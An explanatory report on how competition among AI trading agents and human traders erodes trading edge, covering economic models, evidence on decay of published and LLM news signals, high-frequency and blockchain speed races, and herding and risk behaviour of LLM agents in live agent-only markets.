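# What Happens to AI Advantage When Many AI Agents Compete in the Same Arena

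## What is an AI agent's edge, and why does it depend on rivals?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. Most recent ones are LLM agents, which developers build by connecting a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to tools such as a news search or a trading account. As these agents become more common, they interact more with one another. An arena is any setting in which one agent's result depends on what the other agents do, such as a stock exchange or a queue for a shared computer.

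An agent's edge is how much more profit or success it gets than its rivals in the same arena. Investors also call it alpha. Finance is the natural place to start because economists spent decades modelling and measuring how traders lose their edge before any language model could trade.

### Ability and edge

Absolute ability is how well an agent does a task. A tester can measure it without any rivals by giving the agent a company's accounts, asking it to forecast next quarter's earnings, and comparing the forecast with the figure the company later reports. An edge can be measured only against rivals. Suppose an agent cuts its forecasting error by a third in a year when its rivals cut theirs by half. It is probably a worse investment than before, even though it forecasts better. Its edge can also shrink because more rivals enter, even if no existing rival improves.

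Something like this happened to human fund managers. Taylor, Pastor and Stambaugh (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, found that active mutual funds, whose managers pick investments themselves, became more skilled over time. But the industry was growing too, and as it grew, each fund's ability to beat a passive benchmark declined. The growth kept the extra skill from lifting performance. (Nobody observes skill directly. The finding depends on how well the statistics separate skill from size.)

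The closest evidence for AI comes from simulation. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) simulates markets in which neural networks learn from past data and then trade, and measures how much a trader gains by switching from a small model to a large one. That gain fell by 44% as large models spread through the market.

### What a trading agent does in one cycle

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes LLM trading agents as running in a loop, whereas older quantitative models only produce a forecast. The agent first takes in prices, news, company filings and sometimes images of charts. It then retrieves notes on earlier trades from a memory store. The language model reasons in text about what is likely to happen and proposes an action, which other software turns into an order within set risk limits. The outcome goes back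 into memory, and the cycle starts again.

The instructions can be mundane. In *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of LLM agents making simulated trades in changing markets, the standing prompt requires the agent to fetch real data before any decision, state the purpose of each tool call, and repeat "plan -> tools -> update understanding" until it has enough information to trade. It forbids guessing at prices or account balances. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a blockchain event in which users put up real money and only the agents could trade. Each cycle, the model received market data, its portfolio, its recent tool calls, its memory and the time. Software outside the model executed its orders and enforced limits on them, including a cap on trade size and a limit on slippage, which is how much worse the final price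 could be than the expected price.

Little in this loop is unique to one agent. Agents that read the same news through similar tools can easily find the same bargain, even when different companies built their models.

### One bargain, N traders

The slippage limit exists because of price impact, the amount a trade moves the price against the trader making it. A large buy order uses up the cheapest offers and must then take more expensive ones. Sellers may also raise their prices when they see the demand, in case the buyer has information they lack.

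*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gave economists their standard model of trading on private information. One insider has information about an asset's value. Noise traders place random orders that carry no information. Market makers, the dealers who set the price, see only the total of all orders, so the noise traders' orders hide the insider's. The price moves in proportion to that total, and economists call the price change per unit "Kyle's lambda", or λ. *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (2026) notes that versions of lambda are widely used to measure price impact.

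Suppose an asset trades $10 below its true value, and each unit bought raises the price by $1. Every trader can see the bargain. They all choose their quantities at the same time and pay the final price. People in finance loosely call trading against a mispricing like this arbitrage.

A lone trader who buys 5 units pushes the price up by $5 and earns the remaining $5 on each, for a total of $25. Buying 4 units (4 × $6) or 6 units (6 × $4) would earn $24. So the lone trader stops halfway, with the asset still $5 too cheap.

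With several traders, write G for the initial gap, λ for the price impact of one unit, x for one trader's purchase and Y for everyone else's combined. The trader's profit is

x × (G − λx − λY).

Profit is highest where one more unit adds nothing, which means G − 2λx − λY = 0. Identical traders all buy the same amount, so Y = (N − 1)x, and solving gives:

- units per trader: G / ((N + 1)λ)
- gap left in the price: G / (N + 1)
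- profit per trader: G² / ((N + 1)²λ)

| Traders | Units each | Units in all | Gap left | Profit each | Profit in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | $5 | $25 | $25 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | $2 | $4 | $16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | $1 | $1 | $9 |

*Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (Gong and Liu, 2011) derives the same quantity and profit formulas for the final round of a market with several equally informed insiders.

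Every trader in the table has the same information and uses it equally well, but profit per trader falls by 96% as the number of traders rises from one to nine. The price gets more accurate because the traders' buying closes the gap. Identical traders have no edge over one another, but they share an edge over whoever sells to them, and competition erodes that shared edge.

If the four held back and bought 1.25 units each, they would split the $25 a lone trader would earn, making $6.25 apiece. But any one of them could then earn about $9.77 by buying 3.125 units instead, at the others' expense. They don't hold back because each trader counts the price rise on its own units and ignores the cost it puts on everyone else.

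### What the example leaves out

The table assumes a fixed $1 impact, whereas Kyle's market makers adjust the impact to the amount of informed trading they expect. Solving Gong and Liu's final-round equations with that adjustment, and rescaling so that a lone trader still earns $25 on average, gives a combined $20 for four traders and $15 for nine. The total falls more slowly than in the table, but each trader's share still drops from $25 to $5 and then to about $1.67.

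Rivals also affect how long an edge lasts. Kyle's insider, given many rounds, trades gradually and reveals the information a little at a time. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) puts several traders with the same information into such a market and finds that they compete aggressively, so most of their information reaches the price very rapidly. This result depends on the traders having the same information. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) reviews models in which each rival has a different piece of information, and a trader may prefer to wait for a competitor to reveal something first. Agents that all read the same public data seem closer to the traders in Holden and Subrahmanyam's model.

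The example also assumes that traders know how many rivals they have. Real traders usually don't, which makes crowding dangerous. Crowding means that many participants hold the same position or follow the same strategy at once, and Stein (2009), in *Presidential Address*, stressed that for many strategies a trader cannot know how many peers are entering the same trade. Suppose nine traders each believe there are only four. Each buys 2 units, and the price rises by $18, leaving the asset overpriced by $8. Each trader loses $16, even though the asset was underpriced at the start.

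Stein's own example is from 2001–2002, when the index company MSCI reweighted its stock indices. Arbitrageurs bought the shares whose weights were about to rise and sold those whose weights were about to fall. Too many had the same idea, so prices overshot and the expected gains did not arrive. *Trading in Crowded Markets* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2025) models this mistake formally. Its traders can adjust their orders to the price, so the damage is milder than in the nine-trader blunder. Those who underestimate the crowd take larger positions and earn less than they expected, because the price already contains more of their information than they think.

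Competition among AI agents may well produce prices that reflect public information better but reveal less of the information that is not yet public. Shimao distinguishes an investor who visits a supplier and discovers strong orders from one whose AI model finds a subtle pattern in published reports. Both can move the price, but only the first adds a new fact. In one of Shimao's model markets, advanced AI led investors to rely less on their private clues, and prices revealed those clues about 16% less precisely. In the neural-network markets, prices became more useful to observers with little computing power and less useful to those who could already do the analysis themselves.

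The formula also assumes that traders play their best response, which LLM agents may not do. In an experiment reported in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), AI agents traded in a prediction market (a market in bets on future events). They struggled to reason about one another as the setting grew more complex, which made prices less efficient.

### Why some edge has to remain

The table suggests that enough competitors would eliminate profits. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, a 1980 paper by the economists Grossman and Stiglitz, explains why that conclusion is incomplete when information costs money to gather.

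In one model of a market, each trader decides whether to pay for information about an asset. Those who pay buy when the asset is cheap, which pushes up the price, so those who don't pay can learn something by watching it. As more traders pay, the advantage of paying shrinks, because the price reveals more of the information and each informed trader has fewer uninformed ones to trade against.

Suppose the market price revealed all the information that traders pay for. Any trader who pays could then stop, read the price, and do just as well. Every trader would reason this way, so nobody would pay. But then the price would contain no information, and it would be worthwhile for someone to buy information again, so the market would have no equilibrium.

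Random variation in the asset's supply, or noise, breaks this loop because uninformed traders can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or scarce supply. The price then reveals only part of the information, and traders keep paying for it until the extra gain just covers the cost. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". In their model, more noise doesn't make prices less informative in the end, because just enough additional traders become informed to offset it.

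In the $10 example, the cost of research determines how much of the edge survives. If research costs each trader $3, four traders can enter, each earning $4 before that cost. A fifth would cut everyone's earnings to about $2.78, less than the research costs, so it stays out and the asset remains $2 too cheap. If research costs $1, nine traders can enter and the gap shrinks to $1. If the number of traders didn't have to be whole, entry would stop when the gap equals √(λ × research cost).

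Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that if language models make it cheap to analyse public documents, the edge from doing so should become small, though it should not vanish while computing still costs money. Edges that rest on expensive or exclusive facts are better protected. They also expected little trading in markets where information is very cheap, because traders who believe nearly the same thing have little reason to trade.

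Their proof covers one model, in which traders take the price as given. *Revealing information* (Allmis, Pin and Vega Redondo, 2026) describes how later economists addressed the paradox by modeling traders who allow for their own effect on the price, as the traders in the $10 example do. We have to measure how fast real trading signals decay, because theory alone does not give the rate.

### Which arenas work like this

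The example fits arenas where agents divide a prize that their effort does not enlarge. In the trading case, every dollar the buyers make is a dollar the sellers gave up by selling too cheaply. Allmis and colleagues make the same point about their own model, which is zero-sum once the asset's value is known. A single-item auction comes close to this. More bidders with the same estimate of the item's worth push up the price, and the winner's profit passes to the seller.

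Competition in product markets also shrinks the firms' edge, but it increases the total gain. Allmis and colleagues point out that their traders' best responses have the same form as those in Cournot competition, the textbook model of firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose the first unit is worth $10 more to buyers than it costs to make, and each further unit is worth $1 less than the one before. One firm then makes 5 units and earns $25, while nine firms together make 9 units and earn $9, as in the table. But the buyers' gain rises from $12.50 to $40.50, so the total rises from $37.50 to $49.50, because the nine firms make goods that a single firm would not have made.

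Trading can also benefit outsiders, since companies and lenders use prices to make decisions. The traders' accounts don't include those benefits, and Grossman and Stiglitz were careful not to make claims about them. Research resembles the $10 case even less. If ten agents look for a new drug and two find different ones that work, the second discovery doesn't cancel the first, even if only one agent can win the race for a patent. In some arenas, rivalry makes the total gain smaller. When ten agents send jobs to the same server at once, all ten lose time that nobody else gains.

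## Do trading edges shrink once many traders use them?

In the $10 example, nine equally informed traders each earned a twenty-fifth of what a lone trader would have made. In real markets, researchers can rarely count the traders acting on a given signal, but they can look for events that reveal a signal to many traders on a known date, such as publication in an academic journal.

### Stock predictors before and after publication

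McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics that 80 published studies had linked to later stock returns. One is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. For each characteristic they formed a long-short portfolio, which typically bought the fifth of stocks that should do best according to the original study and sold short the fifth that should do worst. (A short seller sells borrowed shares and profits if the price drops.) Market-wide movements largely cancel out, so the portfolio's return is roughly the return linked to the characteristic itself.

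They compared each portfolio's returns in the years the original study covered, in the gap between the end of those data and journal publication, and after publication, up to 2013. The gap averaged 56 months. The average portfolio earned 0.582% a month in the original study period. Using a regression, they estimated that returns were 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower during the gap and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication.

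The gap helps separate luck from competition. Researchers who search through enough variables will find some that worked by chance, and those should stop working as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone reads about them. But most traders can act on a finding only once they know of it. So McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that statistical bias could explain, since some traders saw early drafts and may have started trading before publication. The remaining 32 percentage points are their minimum estimate for the effect of traders who learned from the research.

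Other evidence also suggests that investors read the papers and traded on them. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks involved, and short selling increased in stocks with low predicted returns relative to those with high predicted returns. A published predictor's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of predictors not yet published, as one would expect if the same investors were trading on all the published ones. Returns after publication were lower for predictors that relied on stocks that are cheap and easy to trade. If the original returns had only been compensation for risk, publication would have given investors no reason to change their trades.

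Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have weakened every predictor at once. To check for this, McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the average predictor in the same month. They still found a 53% fall after publication.

How much of the fall is due to competition is debatable. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper on the website of the investment firm CFM, examines which published predictors lose the most. The year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation, and newer predictors lose more. Competition could explain this, since traders were putting more money into published strategies in later years. So could overfitting, which means tuning a rule so closely to past data that it fits chance patterns, since researchers had also tried more variables by then. The other important factors all relate to overfitting.

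Returns declined unevenly and did not fall to zero. McLean and Pontiff's estimates for single years are noisy, but they show little further loss in the first two years after publication. Returns were then about 0.41 points a month below the original level in the third year and 0.43 points below in the fourth. From the sixth year on, they averaged 0.34 points below, which leaves about 42% of the original return. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that some edge has to remain to pay for finding it would predict some remaining return, but not how much.

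### News signals as language models spread

McLean and Pontiff's data end long before ChatGPT's release. The most direct evidence on language models comes from Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, since updated with data up to May 2024. They gave GPT-4 news headlines about 4,123 US stocks and asked whether each headline was good, bad or neutral for the share price. The headlines began in October 2021, just after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included the price movements that followed.

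The portfolio bought stocks with good overnight news and sold short those with bad news. It gained an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs, because prices took about two days to reflect the headlines. Only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have kept much of that gain.

Lopez-Lira and Tang track the strategy with its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A strategy that beats the safe asset by 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. The ratio can drop because returns get smaller or more erratic.

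| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The last column, which is not from the paper, uses a rule of thumb for independent daily returns that the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about one divided by the square root of the number of years. The drop from the first row to the last is about twice its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it but can't be ruled out. Without the first quarter, the remaining decline could easily be due to chance.

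Lopez-Lira and Tang call the link between the decline and language models suggestive, and say changing market conditions may also have contributed. The timing makes it hard to attribute the decline to ChatGPT alone, since the biggest drop came between late 2021 and 2022 and ChatGPT launched only in November 2022. Professional investors may have started using language models earlier. GPT-3.5 came out in March 2022, and the paper cites evidence that asset managers' use of generative AI rose sharply that year. But the paper follows one strategy through time and has no data on who was trading on similar signals. Comparing stocks that language-model users trade heavily with stocks they ignore would be more convincing.

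More recent data suggest that traders who act on news several days late now gain little from reading it. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) tests portfolios from 2023 to 2026 that open positions five trading days after a news event and close them around the twentieth. One portfolio traded against the news at small companies, for example by shorting a stock after a positive story about a product launch. It earned 15.8% a year before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.35. However, a portfolio that shorted every small company in the news, whether the news was good or bad, did just as well, so reading the news added nothing. Another portfolio followed the direction of legal and regulatory news. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.66 before costs, and a cost of 0.1% per trade eliminated the gain. Both portfolios start after the two days in which Lopez-Lira and Tang found their profits, so they can't show whether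 those early profits have disappeared.

### A strong news strategy and its disputed decline

Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, report a far more durable signal. They converted 6.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022 into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning inside a language model. Part of any article is predictable. For instance, a company with heavy debts tends to attract articles about debt. They removed the part they could predict from standard data about each stock and traded each month on the rest, which they call "pure news".

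The resulting portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1, against 1.4 for the best of 132 known return patterns over the same years. Delaying trades by one month cut the advantage from a month's news by about half, but the advantage stayed statistically significant for at least a year and a half. This decay differs from McLean and Pontiff's because a strategy of trading on fresh news can stay profitable for decades even if each piece of news loses much of its value within weeks.

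Didisheim and colleagues write that the strategy's accumulated gain "does not appear to decay late in the sample". Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, report that its Sharpe ratio, measured over rolling five-year windows, fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018. They attribute the fall to crowding. The two descriptions are compatible, because lower or more volatile returns near the end are easy to miss on a chart of gains accumulated over a quarter of a century. A ratio above 2 is still excellent compared with those of the other 132 patterns.

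But crowding by language-model agents can't be the explanation. The data end in December 2022, one month after ChatGPT's launch, and the strategy's embedding model came out about a year later, so nobody could have traded this exact strategy during that period. Funds with older text-reading software may have captured some of the same mispricing, so more general crowding remains possible.

Some of the apparent decline could also come from the language model's hindsight. A model that has read about a company's later success may represent that company differently, and so help to pick winners in old data. The model has less hindsight about test periods closer to the end of its training text, so measured profits fall even if no rival trades on the signal.

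*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) found that Llama-2, whose training text ends in September 2022, predicted returns better than an older, smaller model, mostly because of lasting information about each company. That advantage had largely disappeared by the end of Llama-2's training period and did not recover. The paper's calculations show that memory could produce this pattern, but not that it did.

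Didisheim and colleagues had anticipated the problem and reran their strategy, first with a series of models that had seen only text available at each date, and then with a model of the same design trained on text up to 2022. The Sharpe ratios were 1.63 and 1.61, so foresight made no difference. He objects that these models are too weak for the comparison to reveal much about larger ones. Both ratios were also about half the original 3.1. Didisheim and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the weaker models, but it would also occur if the larger model's memory had inflated the original figure, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

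Slow reaction to news may not explain the profits at all. In He's tests, company information drawn from news more than three years old still predicted returns, and prices are unlikely to take that long to adjust to news. Perhaps some companies offer higher returns for long periods, because they are riskier or because investors persistently misprice them, and news coverage can be used to identify these companies. Competition would erode returns that come from mispricing, but not necessarily those that compensate investors for risk.

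In He's tests on next-day returns, a simple forecast beat the forecasts from embeddings. The simple forecast was the average past return after each type of event, such as an analyst downgrade. This result matters more for anyone hoping that a better model will bring a lasting edge, because if a table of past averages is enough, an agent trading on news faces many rivals who have no language model.

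### A formula for how fast an edge fades

The signal half-life is the time in which a trading signal loses half of its excess return. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, offer a formula for it:

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ).

Here θ is the monthly rate at which the signal would fade without AI traders, and δ is the extra rate that AI traders add. The formula assumes exponential decay, in which the signal loses the same proportion of its remaining strength every month. After t months, the share left is e^(−(θ + δ)t). Setting that share to one half and solving for t gives a half-life of ln 2/(θ + δ), where ln 2 is about 0.693.

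Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month. With no AI traders, the half-life is 0.693 / 0.012, or about 58 months. They put the current half-life at 18 months, so θ + δ must be 0.0385, which makes δ about 0.0265.

The 18-month figure is partly an assumption. Meng and Chen's abstract presents it as a result of the model when 70% of institutions use AI and their signals are fairly similar. But their calibration summary lists it as an input, the observed half-life of recent signals, and they derive δ from it. The tests that follow don't show whether the figure is right, because they use simulated portfolios and fund returns that Meng and Chen tuned to resemble real ones. For example, the reported 42% rise in the similarity of institutions' portfolios occurs in such a simulation. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between AI adoption and signal decay.

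They also write that each additional AI investor shortens the life of signals "at an increasing rate". The formula gives the opposite result for equal increases in δ:

| Extra decay δ (per month) | Half-life (months) | Months lost from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8 | – |
| 0.0265 | 18.0 | 39.8 |
| 0.0530 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.0795 | 7.6 | 3.1 |

The first 0.0265 of extra decay cuts a signal's half-life by 40 months, and doubling that extra decay cuts it by only about 7 more. In the paper's main version, δ rises faster and faster as AI spreads, which may be what the remark refers to. Even so, Meng and Chen find that the half-life curve flattens as adoption grows. If they are right about the rest, most of the drop in half-life happens early in adoption.

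Meng and Chen's formula for δ also has problems. They write it as Nφρa/λ, where N is the number of institutions, φ the share using AI, ρ the similarity of their signals, a how aggressively they trade, and λ the price impact. A larger price impact should close a mispricing sooner, but dividing by λ makes it close later. In their derivation, AI traders also buy on the true signal whether or not their errors are alike, yet the formula makes δ zero when ρ is zero. It seems safer to treat δ as unknown than to compute it from adoption figures.

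The starting value of 58 months is also poorly supported. Meng and Chen credit it to McLean and Pontiff, who did not estimate a half-life and said they knew of no theory for the shape of the decline. Exponential decay with a 58-month half-life would leave about a quarter of a predictor's return ten years after publication. But McLean and Pontiff's predictors kept about 42% of their returns on average from the sixth year on, with no clear sign of falling toward zero.

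In Meng and Chen's equations, θ + δ is the speed at which one mispricing closes, and new mispricings keep arriving. Long-run profit is proportional to 1/(θ + δ), so a rise from 0.012 to 0.0385 would cut it by 69%, and it would then stay at that lower level. This looks closer to the partial decline that McLean and Pontiff found than to a signal that keeps halving. Meng and Chen add that profit can shrink further when AI models retrain on prices that their own trades have distorted.

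### When every trader is still learning

All these models and tests assume that traders know how to use a signal. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) simulated traders who have to learn this by trading. Their agents use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and shifts towards the profitable ones. Each agent divides its money between a safe asset and one of ten US stocks. The agents' orders move the stock's price, and real data determine how the other investors in the market behave.

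Gufler and colleagues compared these agents with ideal traders who know exactly how prices form. The agents nearly always adjusted their behavior in the right direction. They bought more when public information pointed to higher returns, and each held back more when it had more money, because its trades moved prices more. But as the number of agents grew, their profits fell short of what the ideal traders would earn under the same competition.

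The cause is exploration. An agent that is still learning has to place some orders at random to see what happens. Those orders move the price, so every other agent's return reflects both its own decision and its rivals' experiments. Adding more learners therefore makes it harder for each one to learn.

Training also leaves the agents poorly prepared to trade against one another. Each agent learns while its rivals are still experimenting, when much of their buying is random. Once trained, the agents all buy when the public information is good, but they don't fully allow for the others doing the same. With more competitors, they scaled up their positions too aggressively.

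In the $10 example, competition cost the traders money but made the price more accurate. Here, some of the lost profit brought no gain in accuracy. The agents still made the market more efficient, but prices stayed more predictable than they would have been with ideal traders and reacted more sharply to temporary shocks. So a fall in AI traders' profits doesn't prove that competition has eliminated the mispricing.

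Gufler and colleagues prevented collusion by not letting the agents base their decisions on past trades. Their result applies most directly to agents that learn while trading. An LLM agent trained beforehand has less need for random orders, but its developers probably tested it on historical prices, which don't react to its trades or its rivals' trades. The same is true of the news portfolios above. Gufler and colleagues warn that such tests may overstate what AI traders can earn once many of them interact.

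### Where the lost profit goes

When traders compete by buying more, their lost profit goes to the sellers, who get a better price, but when they compete to be first, they can spend much of that profit on speed. Suppose five equally fast firms all see a $100 gain that only the first to arrive can take. Each wins a fifth of the time, so each is willing to spend up to $20 per race on being fast. If they all spend $20, the entire gain is gone, but their combined revenue is still $100 per race, so an outsider who saw only revenue would think the edge had survived.

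High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to trade within tiny fractions of a second, run this kind of race. When the price of a share changes on one exchange, traders can profit from outdated offers on other exchanges until someone cancels or accepts them. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim studied such price gaps between a Chicago futures contract and a New York fund that both track the S&P 500 index. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011. Competition had raised the speed needed to win, but the profit per unit traded hardly changed.

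Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured these races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using about nine weeks of London Stock Exchange message data from 2015. Ordinary trading records show only the winner of a race, but message data also include the failed attempts of firms that arrived too late. Each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London-listed companies, had about one race a minute. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of trading volume.

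The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). But Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate the total stakes at around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Ordinary investors pay for this, because dealers who expect to lose some races quote worse prices to everyone. The six most active firms accounted for over 80% of both wins and losses, so a small group of firms kept racing each other. Part of the money goes to the firms' suppliers, such as the builders of faster data links.

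On blockchains, a bot can pay to go first. A blockchain such as Ethereum processes transactions in batches called blocks, and whoever assembles a block decides the order of its transactions. Bots watch for the same token trading at different prices on two exchanges. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) documented bots bidding against one another for priority by offering higher and higher transaction fees.

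If ten bots with the same costs all see a $100 gap, any bid below $100 gives a rival a reason to bid slightly more. The winner pays close to $100 and keeps almost nothing. The gap still closes, but the gain goes to those who control the order of transactions. Since Ethereum changed its system in 2022, specialist firms called builders have assembled most blocks. Bots pay the builders, who then bid to have their blocks chosen by validators, the participants who add blocks to the chain.

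Some bots keep more than this suggests, because bots are not identical. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025), Wu, Sui, Thiery and Pai studied bots that trade between Ethereum and conventional crypto exchanges. They estimate that 19 major operators extracted $233.8 million from about 7.2 million trades between August 2023 and March 2025, or roughly $32 a trade. Three operators took about three quarters of the total. An operator's earnings depended partly on how closely it was tied to a builder, since an operator that also runs a builder can keep money that its rivals have to pay in bids.

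## How have AI trading agents done in live markets?

Ordinary investors can now give an LLM agent real money to trade, although so far they have not given agents much. The US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents in May 2026. By late September, according to Robinhood (2026), over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That count presumably includes price lookups as well as trades, although *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes the agents as "transacting" that often. Robinhood has since built agents into its app, which about 29 million customers use. Its competitors eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents.

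金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's October earnings call, reports that agent accounts hold more than $250 million. That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, and probably less than $2,000 per account. By default, owners must approve each trade, so many of these agents may only be suggesting trades.

Professional firms use language models widely but rarely let them trade alone. ThinkAdvisor (2026), republishing a Bloomberg report, describes firms using them to read news, draft memos and detect fraud, while people stay in charge of trades with real money. The investment firm Acadian has automated more of its trading, but Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, presents this as AI working under human oversight. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, reports that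 traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Still, the trading firm Optiver gave several models the exam that its interns take, and in *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* it calls them "surprisingly good at learning the basics of trading".

### A market in which only agents could trade

The most detailed public evidence comes from the DX Research Group, which built two trading platforms and then studied the agents on them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) covers both. The first was DX Terminal Pro, the blockchain event in which users put up the money and only agents could trade. It ran for 21 days in February and March 2026, with 3,505 funded accounts that all used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Owners could write a strategy and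 adjust five sliders for settings such as risk and trade size.

The agents traded 12 memecoins. These tokens have no business behind them, so their prices depend almost entirely on how much attention they attract. Each swap cost 2.3% in fees, so buying a token and selling it at the same price lost about 4.5%.

Only 16.2% of accounts finished in profit, and the median account kept about 49% of its value. The group as a whole did much better, with owners withdrawing 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited. Larger accounts losing less, or leaving more of their money unspent, could explain the difference.

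In a closed market, most of what one agent wins comes from other agents, and fees reduce the total. Fees were around $460,000 on about $20 million of trading volume. Most agents could still have lost money even if all of them had been twice as good at picking tokens, so the 16.2% does not measure the model's trading ability.

### Buying and selling together

On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token, FEET, within one hour. At the peak, agents made 441 purchases in a minute. They couldn't send each other messages, but they all saw the same market data, and each purchase added to the volume and price momentum that the next agent saw. The agents may have reacted in the same way to the same news about the token, or they may have reacted to one another's buying. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* names no single cause, but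 suggests that the shared model, similar prompts and shared data all amplified the rush. Separating these causes would require a comparison group running other models.

Agents also sold together. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, which they define as at least 10 accounts selling the same token within 10 minutes. In the largest cascade, agents made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, typically less than 10 seconds apart.

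The total number of cascades is less striking given how much trading took place. The event produced roughly 300,000 blockchain actions. Spread evenly over 12 tokens and 21 days, that is about eight actions per token every ten minutes, of which perhaps four would be sales. Ten sellers is therefore only two or three times the average, and a popular token could reach that number in any busy period. It would be useful to compare the total with the number of cascades that equally active but independent traders would produce. The FEET rush, which involved 45% of active accounts, is much harder to explain as ordinary heavy trading.

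About 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the token being traded. All the agents ran the same model, so they disagreed because of their different settings, strategies and existing holdings. But the 93% figure doesn't rule out agents rushing to trade in the same direction, because it would include trades from a period with 400 purchases and a single sale.

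The accounts' holdings became more alike as well. Barton and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens that two accounts both hold by the number that at least one of them holds. If one account holds tokens A, B and C and another holds B, C and D, they share two tokens out of four, and the index is 0.5. The average over pairs of accounts rose from 0.304 to 0.473 during the event. (The index ignores amounts, so two accounts can score 1 even if one has nearly all its money in a token that the other barely owns.)

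The rules of the event may have caused much of this rise. The organizers periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and used the money in its trading pool to buy the leading token. Suppose every account picks six tokens at random. With 12 to choose from, two accounts will share about three of the nine tokens they hold between them, so the index is about 0.33. With nine to choose from, they will share about four of eight, so the index is 0.5. Removing three tokens would then raise overlap by as much as the researchers observed, without any agent copying another. The purchases of the leading token may also have drawn agents to it by making it look stronger. The rise in overlap, though real, is therefore weak evidence that the agents' thinking converged.

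### The second fleet

The group's second platform, DXAP, is closer to ordinary trading. Its agents trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire, on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. Barton and colleagues' report covers June to August 2026, when about 100 agents were active at a time, most of them running a newer Qwen model. Most accounts held $10,000 in simulated money and traded at live prices, while a few used real money.

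Over the four days to August 15, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades. Retail traders on Hyperliquid with accounts of $1,000 to $100,000 made money on 50% of theirs. Over the week, 15% of the agents were in profit, compared with 53% of the retail accounts.

The nine-point gap in win rates could be due to chance, because it comes from only four days of trading. If the agents' 353 trades were independent, their win rate would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. But trades on the same day depend on the same market movements, and Barton and colleagues warn that calculations like this one give ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. The retail traders faced the same four days, which helps the comparison, but agents bet on rising prices in about 78% of their trades and retail traders in about 60%, so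 a few days of falling prices would hurt the agents more. The researchers also drew the retail sample from a leaderboard, which may favor people who trade well.

The evidence on how agents handled risk is stronger because it covers 6,400 completed positions over almost seven weeks. Traders in perpetual futures can use leverage, taking positions larger than the money they put up. At five times leverage, a 20% price move against the trader would wipe out the stake, and the exchange liquidates the position, or closes it by force, shortly before that point. A careful trader would use less leverage on assets whose prices swing more.

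The agents didn't use less leverage when prices were more volatile. Barton and colleagues sorted the positions into six groups by price volatility over the previous 24 hours. The most volatile group was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest, but median leverage was five in every group. At that leverage, a 20% move against a position wipes out its collateral. If hourly price changes are independent, a move that large is about 13 times the typical daily swing in the calmest group, but only a little over twice that in the most volatile group. The liquidation rate rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile, and the median loss rose from 0.1% to 1%.

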